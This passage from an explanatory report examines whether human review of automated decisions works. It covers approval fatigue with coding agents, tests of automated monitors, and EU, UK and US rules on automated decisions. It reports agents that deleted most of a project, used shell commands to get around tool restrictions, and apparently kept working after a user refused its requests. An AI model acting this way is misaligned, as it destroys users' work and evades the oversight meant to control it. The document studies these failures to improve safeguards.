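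A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. In most cases, the agency concluded that she had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. Wage records are poor evidence of intent, and a person who talks to the claimant has a clear advantage over a computer in judging it.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum that Cigna, a large US health insurer, used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check whether the treatment on a bill matched the patient's diagnosis. Insurance laws and regulations require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They could deny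 a claim without opening the patient's file. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month.

At that speed, the 300,000 denials took 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It says that 94% of the claims PxDx checks are paid automatically and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. It describes the system as simple matching of codes, with no AI. After a class action was filed, Cigna added that the check takes place after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care (Fierce Healthcare's *Cigna hit with class action alleging it used an algorithm*).

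These points affect how we judge the harm. If the other 6% of checked claims are all denials, 300,000 denials imply that the system checked about five million claims and paid 4.7 million of them quickly. Many of the denials may also have been correct, since a computer can reliably compare two codes. But Cigna doesn't explain what a doctor could add in 1.2 seconds. If the codes are enough to decide a claim, the denial is automatic even though a doctor signs it.

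Cigna's doctors also differ from the pilots in the complacency experiments, who could watch the gauges but gradually stopped. According to ProPublica, Cigna's process from the start let doctors reject claims without seeing the file, so even a doctor who stayed alert for the 1.2 seconds would have had almost nothing to judge.

### Kentucky judges and their old habits

People sometimes drift away from the machine's answer. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk assessment when deciding whether to release a defendant on bail before trial. The tool estimated how likely the defendant was to miss court or commit another crime, but the judge still made the decision. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the law professor Megan Stevenson found that judges changed their practice at first but gradually returned to their earlier habits. The reform produced only a small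 increase in releases.

A judge had set bail for years without the tool, in her own settled way. She might also expect much more blame for releasing someone who then committed a crime than for detaining someone who would have behaved well, so her safest course could be to ignore a recommendation to release. The invoice clerk's safest course was to leave the software's hold in place. Both moved towards the answer that took less effort or carried less risk for them, and only the clerk's answer happened to match the software's.

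Stevenson's finding shows that people don't always defer more to a tool the longer they use it. It doesn't show that the judges were right to gradually return to their old habits, because they may have overruled the tool in cases where its advice was better than their own judgment.

### Prompts and plans

A developer who uses a coding agent may face dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day, and approving is nearly always the easiest response. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

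Most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic accepts, so a rate of 97% doesn't by itself prove that anyone was careless.

The company contrasts the 97% with what happens when Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, which users reject 39% of the time. This suggests that they read plans and have opinions about them, but users often reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. A developer may turn down a safe plan because she wants a simpler design. The 39% therefore doesn't show that users would notice one destructive step among ten sensible ones.

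Not reading prompts can also be reasonable. As with the bus company's blocked suppliers, review is worthwhile only if the expected loss it prevents is larger than its cost. Suppose one request in 5,000 would do £2,000 of damage, and reading a request takes fifteen seconds, which costs 15p at the clerk's rate. If a developer would recognise 80% of harmful requests, reading prevents an average of 32p of damage per request, so she should read them. If the requests are cryptic and she would recognise only 17%, reading prevents less than 7p, and she would do better to get on with her work. Unclear prompts therefore make reading less effective, which gives people less reason to read.

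Most approval prompts are unclear. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys existing agents and finds that the typical prompt shows a raw command on a single line. Agents show more detail, such as a preview of the changes, mostly for file edits and plans.

### How "don't ask again" creates a standing permission

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an approval prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user had asked Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex displayed a dense line of code and offered the answer "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". The command `sed -i` changes files in place. A user who chose that answer to replace one word would also let Codex use the command on other files later without asking.

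She reviewed one edit, but the program stored her answer as a rule about a type of command. This standing permission can be much broader than the decision it came from, and it lasts longer than her memory of the original task. Nothing reminds her of the rule when a later command relies on it, because the rule is meant to stop the program from asking her again.

Standing permissions are common. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules are narrow, such as permission to run a code formatter. But 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic treats the second kind as practically equivalent to the first, since a Python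 program can delete files or send them to a stranger. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written a rule, so either nearly all the rule-writers or about half of them had in effect allowed everything.

Users started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

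One case collected by Zhong and colleagues shows how a permission can remain in place after the task it was granted for. A Cursor user turned off the agent's protection against deleting files so that it could remove some duplicates. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) warns developers of these tools not to treat repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants and stop asking. In interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, people described clicking through familiar prompts because they were tired or had a deadline. One said that after a run of similar requests, "I stopped caring". If a tool saved her answers as rules, it would automatically approve later requests based on choices she made out of fatigue.

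People choose differently before they have had to answer any prompts. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 35 people without a software background set rules for a simulated assistant that would handle their email, travel and purchases for a day. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The people and tasks were different from those in Claude Code, but the contrast fits the idea that people give wide permissions to escape prompts, not because they wanted the agent to have that freedom from the start.

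### The test with 1,053 testers

Anthropic directly measured how often people stop a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was about. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

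The testers stopped the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. The company also reported how often the two disagreed, which gives the full set of results:

| | Tester approved | Tester stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 800 | 137 |
| Automated check allowed it | 110 | 6 |

People stopped only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, or about 5% (bottom row). Adding this kind of human approval to the automated check would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

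Testers also did worse as a session went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check performed the same throughout. The testers' decline is what we would expect from approval fatigue, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others.

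Fatigue explains only a small part of the poor result. If the testers had kept up their early rate of 17%, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, still far below 937. Even fresh testers approved roughly five dangerous commands in six, so shorter sessions or more breaks would help only a little.

### How automated checking became the default

Anthropic's alternative to prompts, described in the earlier article, is called "auto mode". It allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can reverse later. A second model checks all other actions. It reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't influence its decision. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass rechecks them.

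On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. Large organisations still had to switch it on, though Anthropic planned to make it their default too. On 22 October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

In Baum and Laux's terms, this moves the user from "in the loop" to "on the loop" for routine commands. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

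The change adds review for some users and removes it for others, depending on what they did before. Auto mode sets aside rules that allow arbitrary code, so someone who had let every Python program run now has a check. It removes a check for someone who read each prompt carefully, which the earlier article concedes is "arguably a regression". The article also says auto mode shouldn't replace careful review of high-stakes infrastructure, and the August announcement still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

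The automated check also makes mistakes. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the check treated this narrow approval as consent to overwrite the project's history.

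### How far to trust Anthropic's comparison

Anthropic published these figures to defend a change to its own product that it had commercial reasons to want. It reports that business customers who use auto mode propose about 25% more code changes. Its commercial interest is a reason to examine the figures closely, but not to dismiss them, because a company with access to millions of sessions can measure things that outsiders can't.

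The testers were not working on their own projects, so they lost no work of their own if they approved a command that deleted a database, and they may just have wanted to finish the session. People with their own work at stake would probably have stopped more than 13.6% of the commands, but it is hard to know how many more. Developers working on their own projects approve 97% of prompts, but that figure doesn't show how many of the prompts were dangerous.

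A test that uses only dangerous commands also can't show how often each reviewer would block safe ones. A program that blocked everything would score 100%. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff, so its results did not come from blocking everything.

The third piece of evidence is weaker. Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

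Those are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and 63 in each contained serious harm. If the safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. The system could flag more auto mode sessions because they run longer and so contain more to flag. Users also chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

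Human approval was more effective in Yan's study, where one group of 34 participants had to approve or deny each of the simulated assistant's 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that she was travelling. Participants blocked these 59.6% of the time, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's test.

Yan's participants had a much easier task than Anthropic's testers. Yan described each action in plain language, with the amount of money or the recipient, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Someone who sees a problem every few prompts has good reason to keep reading. Anthropic's testers saw one problem in a whole session, and it appeared as raw text. But some of the overreach Yan tested was harmless or even welcome. Most people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and it would be odd to treat that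 as the same failure of attention as approving the deletion of a database.

Yan also tested a combination of automated and human review in one group, where a model checked each action and referred anything doubtful to the participant. The model referred all seven cases of overreach, but participants approved 46% of them. So even when an automated check finds every problem, much of the result can still depend on the person who answers the prompt.

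### Damaged files and developers' own accounts

Zhong and colleagues built a file system meant to reduce approval prompts, but they had no product to defend. They collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged or leaked files or were open to such misuse. They judged that the model itself contributed to 168 cases and the limits of the surrounding program to 218, with some cases having more than one cause.

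User review contributed to 105 cases. In 80 of those, the user had let actions go ahead without prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, which even a careful user can't learn from the prompt.

Public reports over-represent dramatic losses, and they can't show how risky it is to switch prompts off because they don't count the sessions without prompts that ended well. But they do confirm that both problems Anthropic describes, people who stop reviewing and prompts that reveal too little, have led to real damage with several companies' agents.

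In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents about how they review the agents' work. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the others, the figure was 67%. Many developers who carefully check code they will have to maintain are evidently less careful about the commands the agent runs while writing it. Those commands can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

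Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those aware of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't aware of any. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavier or more adventurous users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review, so the gap doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless. But it does suggest that warnings alone won't fix the problem, much as Parasuraman and Manzey concluded about instructions.

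In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved by default. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the first figure is probably too high and the other two too low. However, 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that is true, they are most careful roughly where care is most needed, at least when the prompt makes clear what the action is.

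### When the agent tries another way

Refusing a request stops one command, but the agent usually still has its goal. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about using Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask permission. He refused several requests. The agent eventually stopped asking and kept working, and he felt it had found a way around his refusals.

The agent may not have broken a rule, since agents are supposed to look for alternatives and there may have been a harmless one. When an automated check blocks one of Claude's actions, for example, Anthropic instructs Claude to find a safer path and not to work around the block. But the practitioner couldn't tell whether his agent had found a harmless alternative or broken a rule.

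Some agents reach a forbidden result by another route. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, shell commands offered a way around restrictions on the agent's other tools. For instance, an agent that could not read a file with its file-reading tool could print the contents with a shell command. To prevent the result, a reviewer has to refuse every route to it. Suppose there are three routes, and she stops each harmful request 60% of the time, about the rate in Yan's study. If her decisions are independent, she will stop all three only 0.6³, or about 22%, of the time. In practice, the second attempt might make her suspicious, but only if she recognises that it would have the same result as the first.

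Salerno and colleagues suggest that users need a way to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. A "deny" button doesn't distinguish between "don't open my password file" and "don't do anything that needs my password."

### What the evidence leaves open

The case against per-action prompts is strong when requests are frequent, mostly harmless and hard to understand. People then approve almost everything, and an automated check will probably catch more problems. There is much less evidence about a person who receives one request a week, in plain language, to approve a large payment. None of the agent studies tested that situation, and Yan's results suggest that clear descriptions and a higher share of real problems both matter. Whether organisations can make their requests more like that one depends on how they design their work.

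The evidence also doesn't settle how well people review larger pieces of work, because Anthropic reports no test in which it hid a dangerous step in a plan. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected an agent's code changes were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action, including destructive commands. Having something concrete to look at may help, or people who inspect changes may be more careful in general.

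Giving reviewers more information does not always help them catch errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. When they had a long record of its steps with summaries in between, they missed small errors that had a large effect on the result.

Many developers prefer to wait and check the finished work, including about half of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues. This avoids constant interruption and shows what the agent actually changed. But the developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), twelve of whom worked for the same company, gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made the results easier to check. Larger tasks bring back the problem of volume. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with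 the code agents produce.

Checking afterwards also works only when someone can undo the harm. Zhong and colleagues found permanent loss in 40% of the incidents where they could tell whether the user recovered. A developer who reviews the finished changes in the evening can reverse a bad edit but can't take back a password the agent sent to a stranger that morning.

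## What the law counts as human involvement

If a reviewer signs decisions about other people without reading their files, the law may still treat those decisions as automatic. European, British and American rules differ on when a decision counts as automatic.

Suppose a supermarket chain uses software to score job applications. Every day the software proposes to refuse 400 applicants, and a reviewer has to confirm each refusal before the email goes out. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day, she has just over a minute for each. She has had training on the software and may overturn any refusal. Her screen shows the score and a short summary that the software wrote. She opens the full application for about 20 of the 400 applicants and overturns two refusals.

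### Article 22 and token gestures

Article 22 of the GDPR, which was central to the SCHUFA and Uber cases, has applied since May 2018. It restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a job.

A decision can still count as "solely" automated under Article 22 if a person's only part in it was to click a button. The EU's data protection authorities say in joint guidelines, last revised in February 2018, that a company can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, she should consider all the relevant data, and her oversight must be more than a token gesture.

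Under that test, she probably decided the 20 cases in which she opened the application, including those she still refused. For the other 380, she saw only the information the software selected, so those refusals are probably automated decisions.

The supermarket reviewer's override rate of 0.5% doesn't settle the matter, and neither did the bank's 1%. The EDPS is similarly cautious about Viogén, Spanish software that assesses the risk of domestic violence, although an external audit found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. A court would want to know what the reviewer did with the files, just as the Amsterdam judges wanted to know what Uber's staff did.

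Failing the test doesn't make the 380 refusals unlawful. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, and the guidelines accept that an employer with exceptionally many applicants may need software to draw up a shortlist. The chain would then have to let a refused applicant give her side, contest the result and have a person step in. The 20 wouldn't have these rights under Article 22. If the chain bought its scores from a vendor and drew strongly on them, the SCHUFA judgment suggests that the vendor could be making automated decisions too.

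In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The change would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the network welcomed an early compromise text from the member states that appeared to drop the change.

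The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks on the final text can start only after the European Parliament settles its own position, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until the institutions agree on a change, the 2018 version of Article 22 applies.

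### Britain's looser version

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with less strict provisions, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so the regulators' interpretation has become part of the statute. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

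The supermarket's 380 refusals would probably still count as automated, but a British company no longer needs one of the three exceptions for most automated decisions with significant effects. It has to tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, remain more tightly restricted.

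The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, said in AI guidance written before the change that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The supermarket's reviewer agrees 99.5% of the time, so she would need good records. A log of opened files would help her show a genuine assessment in 20 cases, but it would be evidence against her in the other 380.

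The chain could instead admit that the 380 refusals are automatic and have her spend her time on appeals. Some applicants would be better off, since she can do more for them by reading a complaint and the full application than by signing a refusal. This benefit depends on whether refused applicants learn that they can appeal and then do so.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act can apply whether or not a decision was solely automated. It lists recruitment software that filters applications as high-risk, however carefully the employer reviews the results. The obligations are split between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

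The provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing it must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it in any particular situation and stop it safely. They must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The article calls this tendency automation bias and mentions in particular systems that make recommendations to people.

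The Act requires the provider to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of automation bias, but doesn't require reviewers to be free of it. A warning on the screen might be enough to comply. But the supermarket's reviewer could know all about the bias and still have only a minute for each applicant, and the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed suggest that a warning is unlikely to change her behaviour. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also argues that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce, and that the Act focuses on providers and does too little about design and context as causes of the bias. The employer controls much of that context, including how many applications the reviewer gets.

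Employers must also give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A regulator could argue that support includes enough time, but neither article mentions time or sets a maximum caseload. The chain could probably comply on paper, since its reviewer has training, authority and an override button.

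The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces from a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can waive the second check for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

None of these duties applies to the supermarket yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. The legislators blamed delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

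Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully puts a model of recruitment software on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling copies without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant change to the design. It isn't clear that changing a cut-off on a settings page would count as one, though it could lead to far more rejections than a redesign would.

The European Union also softened a general duty to train staff. Companies that provide or use AI must now take measures to help their employees understand it, but don't have to guarantee a particular level of understanding. The stricter rule that people who oversee high-risk systems must be competent still applies.

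### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. Companies that already use such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. This is the most precise of the five definitions, and it's easy to apply to the supermarket. The reviewer can interpret the score and has the authority to reject it. But for 380 applicants she didn't open the file that held the other relevant information, so the chain's software substantially replaced her.

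The chain would have to tell applicants about the software beforehand and explain on request how it used the result. Californians can often opt out of automated decisions, but an employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out in hiring if it uses the tool only to assess whether people can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A rejected applicant might therefore get an explanation but have no right to have a person read her application.

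Colorado passed an AI law in 2024, postponed it from February to June 2026, and then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law covers technology that materially influences an important decision, so the chain can't avoid it by adding a reviewer, even a diligent one. Someone who is refused can correct inaccurate data and ask for meaningful human review, to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. The chain might argue that reviewing hundreds of refusals a day isn't commercially reasonable, but that would be harder to argue if only five people a day asked for a review.

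| Rules | Start date for the supermarket | What brings a decision under them | The 380 unopened applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | Automation alone makes a significant decision | Probably covered, and the chain needs an exception |
| UK Act of 2025 | 5 February 2026 | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Probably covered, but usually allowed with safeguards |
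| EU AI Act | 2 December 2027 | The system is on the high-risk list | Covered, and so are the 20 she opened |
| California | 1 January 2027 | Technology replaces or substantially replaces a person's decision | Probably covered, with notice and an explanation |
| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | Technology materially influences the decision | Covered, and so are the 20 she opened |

### Information, competence, authority and time

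Although the tests have different triggers, they all depend in some form on whether the reviewer had the relevant information, understood the system and could change the result. All three conditions are harder to meet than they look.

An explanation from the software can mislead a reviewer. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. When the software recommended the wrong treatment and added a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately. The application itself would help the supermarket's reviewer more than an explanation of the score, because the explanation comes from the system she is supposed to check.

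Professional experience doesn't guarantee competent review either. In a 2023 study of 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms, wrong suggestions from an AI significantly reduced accuracy at every level of experience. The EDPS recommends that training include examples of the system's failures, since seeing them can reduce automation bias. A course that covered only how to use the supermarket's dashboard would not meet that recommendation.

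A lawyer who reads only the written procedure can overestimate how much power a person has to change an automated decision. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. The procedure allowed advisers to override the software, but they had heavy caseloads and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

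Legislators leave out sufficient review time more often than any other condition, though the EDPS recommends it. If reviewing an application properly takes four minutes, 400 applications take almost 27 hours, or a day's work for nearly four people. A company with only one reviewer can't meet the other conditions for every applicant, however well it trains that person. Legislators may have avoided a fixed minimum because a reviewer can confirm a missing licence within a minute but needs far longer to assess a complicated career. They could still require employers to measure how long a proper review takes and employ enough reviewers to do it.

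### What the rules miss

Article 22 and the British and Californian rules on automated decisions don't apply if the chain's reviewer genuinely considers all 400 applications. This exemption encourages real review when that is the cheapest way to satisfy the test. But if regulators rarely check, a convincing imitation costs less, and it also deprives applicants of their right to ask for a person. Colorado's law and the AI Act avoid this problem by covering decisions that software merely assists, though they also place duties on employers whose reviewers are already careful.

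A second weakness is that much of what agents do falls outside the rules on decisions about people. If PocketOS had been a European company, the GDPR would have required it to protect its customers' data against accidental loss, but Article 22 would not have required a person to approve the deletion of its database, because the agent wasn't making a decision about anyone. The AI Act also doesn't list ordinary coding agents as high-risk.

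The AI Act covers some infrastructure, including safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. The 2026 amendments clarified what a safety component is. A system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The European Union explains that this excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as efficiency, automation or optimising performance, so software that adjusts a power plant's pumps to save fuel would have no safety function. The software could still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, but its owner would have to work that out before any failure occurred.

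Agents also take long chains of small steps, while most of these rules assume a single decision that a person can review at a clear moment. Suppose the supermarket lets an agent manage staff absences. An employee misses a shift because her son is in hospital. The agent finds no message from her, marks the absence as unexplained, offers her next three shifts to colleagues and drafts a formal warning. Only the warning looks like a decision. A manager reads it carefully and rejects it, but the employee has still lost three days' pay.

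A court might treat the loss of the shifts as an automated decision in its own right, as the SCHUFA judges did with the score. But someone would first have to notice which step caused the harm. The AI Act's stop button would help only a manager who was watching at the time. The Act also requires a high-risk system's logs to be kept for at least six months, which would be more useful because the employee's lawyer could try to reconstruct the chain of steps afterwards.

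The United States has no general federal test of human involvement, so older consumer law has to fill part of the gap. In April 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told lawmakers that the agency would use its existing powers against AI-assisted fraud and deceptive claims about AI. Koenig (2026) reports in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* that he also opposed giving the agency general responsibility for AI.

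Those powers cover unfair and deceptive practices by businesses, with no exception for practices carried out through software, so a company whose agent misleads customers would have trouble blaming the agent. They could also apply to the vendor of the supermarket's software if it promised that a person reviews every refusal while knowing that most of its customers' reviewers never opened the applications. But the powers don't entitle a refused applicant to a review.

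### Does an oversight duty protect bad systems?

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks that requirements for human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies require. He also argued that the requirements therefore make faulty or inappropriate systems look safe enough to use. A government can justify adopting such a system by pointing to the official who supervises it, then leave that official to take the blame when it goes wrong.

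Green would start earlier, by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification before the agency went ahead. For the supermarket, this would mean testing whether reviewers with a minute per applicant catch the software's mistakes, before relying on them to do so.

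The EDPS accepts much of the criticism. It cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. The providers had assumed that doctors would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the software. The EDPS concludes that oversight should complement a sound system and can't make up for a defective one.

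The EDPS nevertheless thinks oversight can work, and takes four necessary conditions for it from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The operator must have a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning a real commitment to reducing the risks to the people affected. These conditions are not legal tests, and the EDPS states that it is not interpreting the law.

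A commitment to the people affected is the hardest of the four to secure. In experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, participants were no more likely to follow an AI designed to be fair than one that wasn't, and employees tended to put the company's interests above fairness. The supermarket's reviewer could have all the time and information she needs, and a button to override the AI, and still apply her employer's unfair preferences.

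For this reason the EDPS also draws on Johann Laux's 2023 proposal to build distrust of the reviewers into the institution. Organisations would have to justify each system in a report, rotate the people who supervise it, have several people share decisions and limit each body's powers. They would also publish tests of how well the oversight works, and people harmed by a decision could go to court. Much of this resembles what Green wants. Laux and Green disagree mainly about whether individual reviewers are worth improving once the institution around them works well.

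The Uber case supports keeping the legal duty, because without Article 22 the court would have had less reason to ask what the company's reviewers contributed. Green's objection is stronger where nobody asks for evidence of their contribution and a reviewer's name on the file is enough to exempt a decision from the rules.

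## Limits enforced outside the model

Before an agency relies on human reviewers, Green wants evidence that they catch a system's mistakes. An organisation can also prevent some mistakes, or limit the harm they do, before a reviewer sees anything. A refund or a deletion requires a credential and a system that accepts it, so limits set on either one apply whatever the model writes.

### Credentials that can only read

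With a read-only credential, the marketplace's complaints agent can look up orders and recommend a freeze, but the payments API will reject any freeze it requests. Someone then has to carry out the agent's advice by hand, which is the kind of work Google's data-centre operators grew tired of.

Read access can still do harm. An agent might copy a customer's address into a message to a stranger, or find a more powerful credential in the files it reads.

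The division between reading and writing is also coarse, since drafting a reply and paying a supplier both count as writing. Yan had three people label 120 tools by what they do, such as send, delete or spend. Labels inferred only from a tool's access level (read, write or admin) matched theirs exactly for 17% of the tools. If the payments system offers only these levels, the marketplace can't let its agent add a note to an account without also letting it change bank details. Only the system's owner can create narrower permissions.

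### Credentials for one action

If an analyst approves a freeze on seller 4471, a separate program could issue a token that the payments API accepts once, within five minutes, and only for freezing that seller. The agent couldn't use the token on seller 4417, and a copy left in a file would stop working once the token was used or expired.

On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026) and five partner agencies released guidance on adopting AI agents. CyberScoop reports that the agencies recommend short-lived credentials and a verified identity for each agent. They also want system designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval.

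A token of this kind doesn't prevent a mistakenly approved action. It also adds little protection if the program issues one whenever the agent requests it, because the agent can then get a new token for every wrong freeze. It takes more work to implement than an ordinary password, since the API has to check the seller, the action and the time. If the issuing program breaks down, even urgent freezes have to wait.

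### A gateway for every tool call

A *gateway* is a program between the agent and all the services it uses. The agent holds no credentials for those services. It sends each tool call to the gateway, which checks the call against its rules and either forwards it with the right credential, holds it for a person to review, or refuses it. The marketplace can write the rule "no deletions" once, and the gateway will apply it to email, files and payments.

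To apply that rule, the gateway has to identify which tools delete things. Someone can label six tools by hand in an afternoon, but an agent that connects to new MCP servers may encounter hundreds. Yan built a gateway in which a language model labels each tool from its name, description and input format. In a simulated ban on each kind of action, the gateway let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user lowered the share wrongly let through to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

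Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate on everyday tools may be lower. But none of the descriptions was intentionally misleading, and a dishonest server owner could write one that was. Yan concludes that this labelling isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

Yan's labels also describe a tool in general, but the same tool can refund £5 or £5,000, so a gateway needs further rules to check amounts. The gateway also adds a short delay to every call and concentrates risk, because anyone who breaks into it gains all the credentials.

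### Rules that users write in advance

Someone has to write the gateway's rules, and Yan's August 2026 study, with 113 participants, also tested whether ordinary users could do it. One group decided on all 18 of the simulated assistant's actions, a second decided only on those a model referred to them, and a third worked under "allow", "ask" or "never" rules they had written beforehand. Seven of the actions were overreach, and the participants' tasks required the other 11.

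| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
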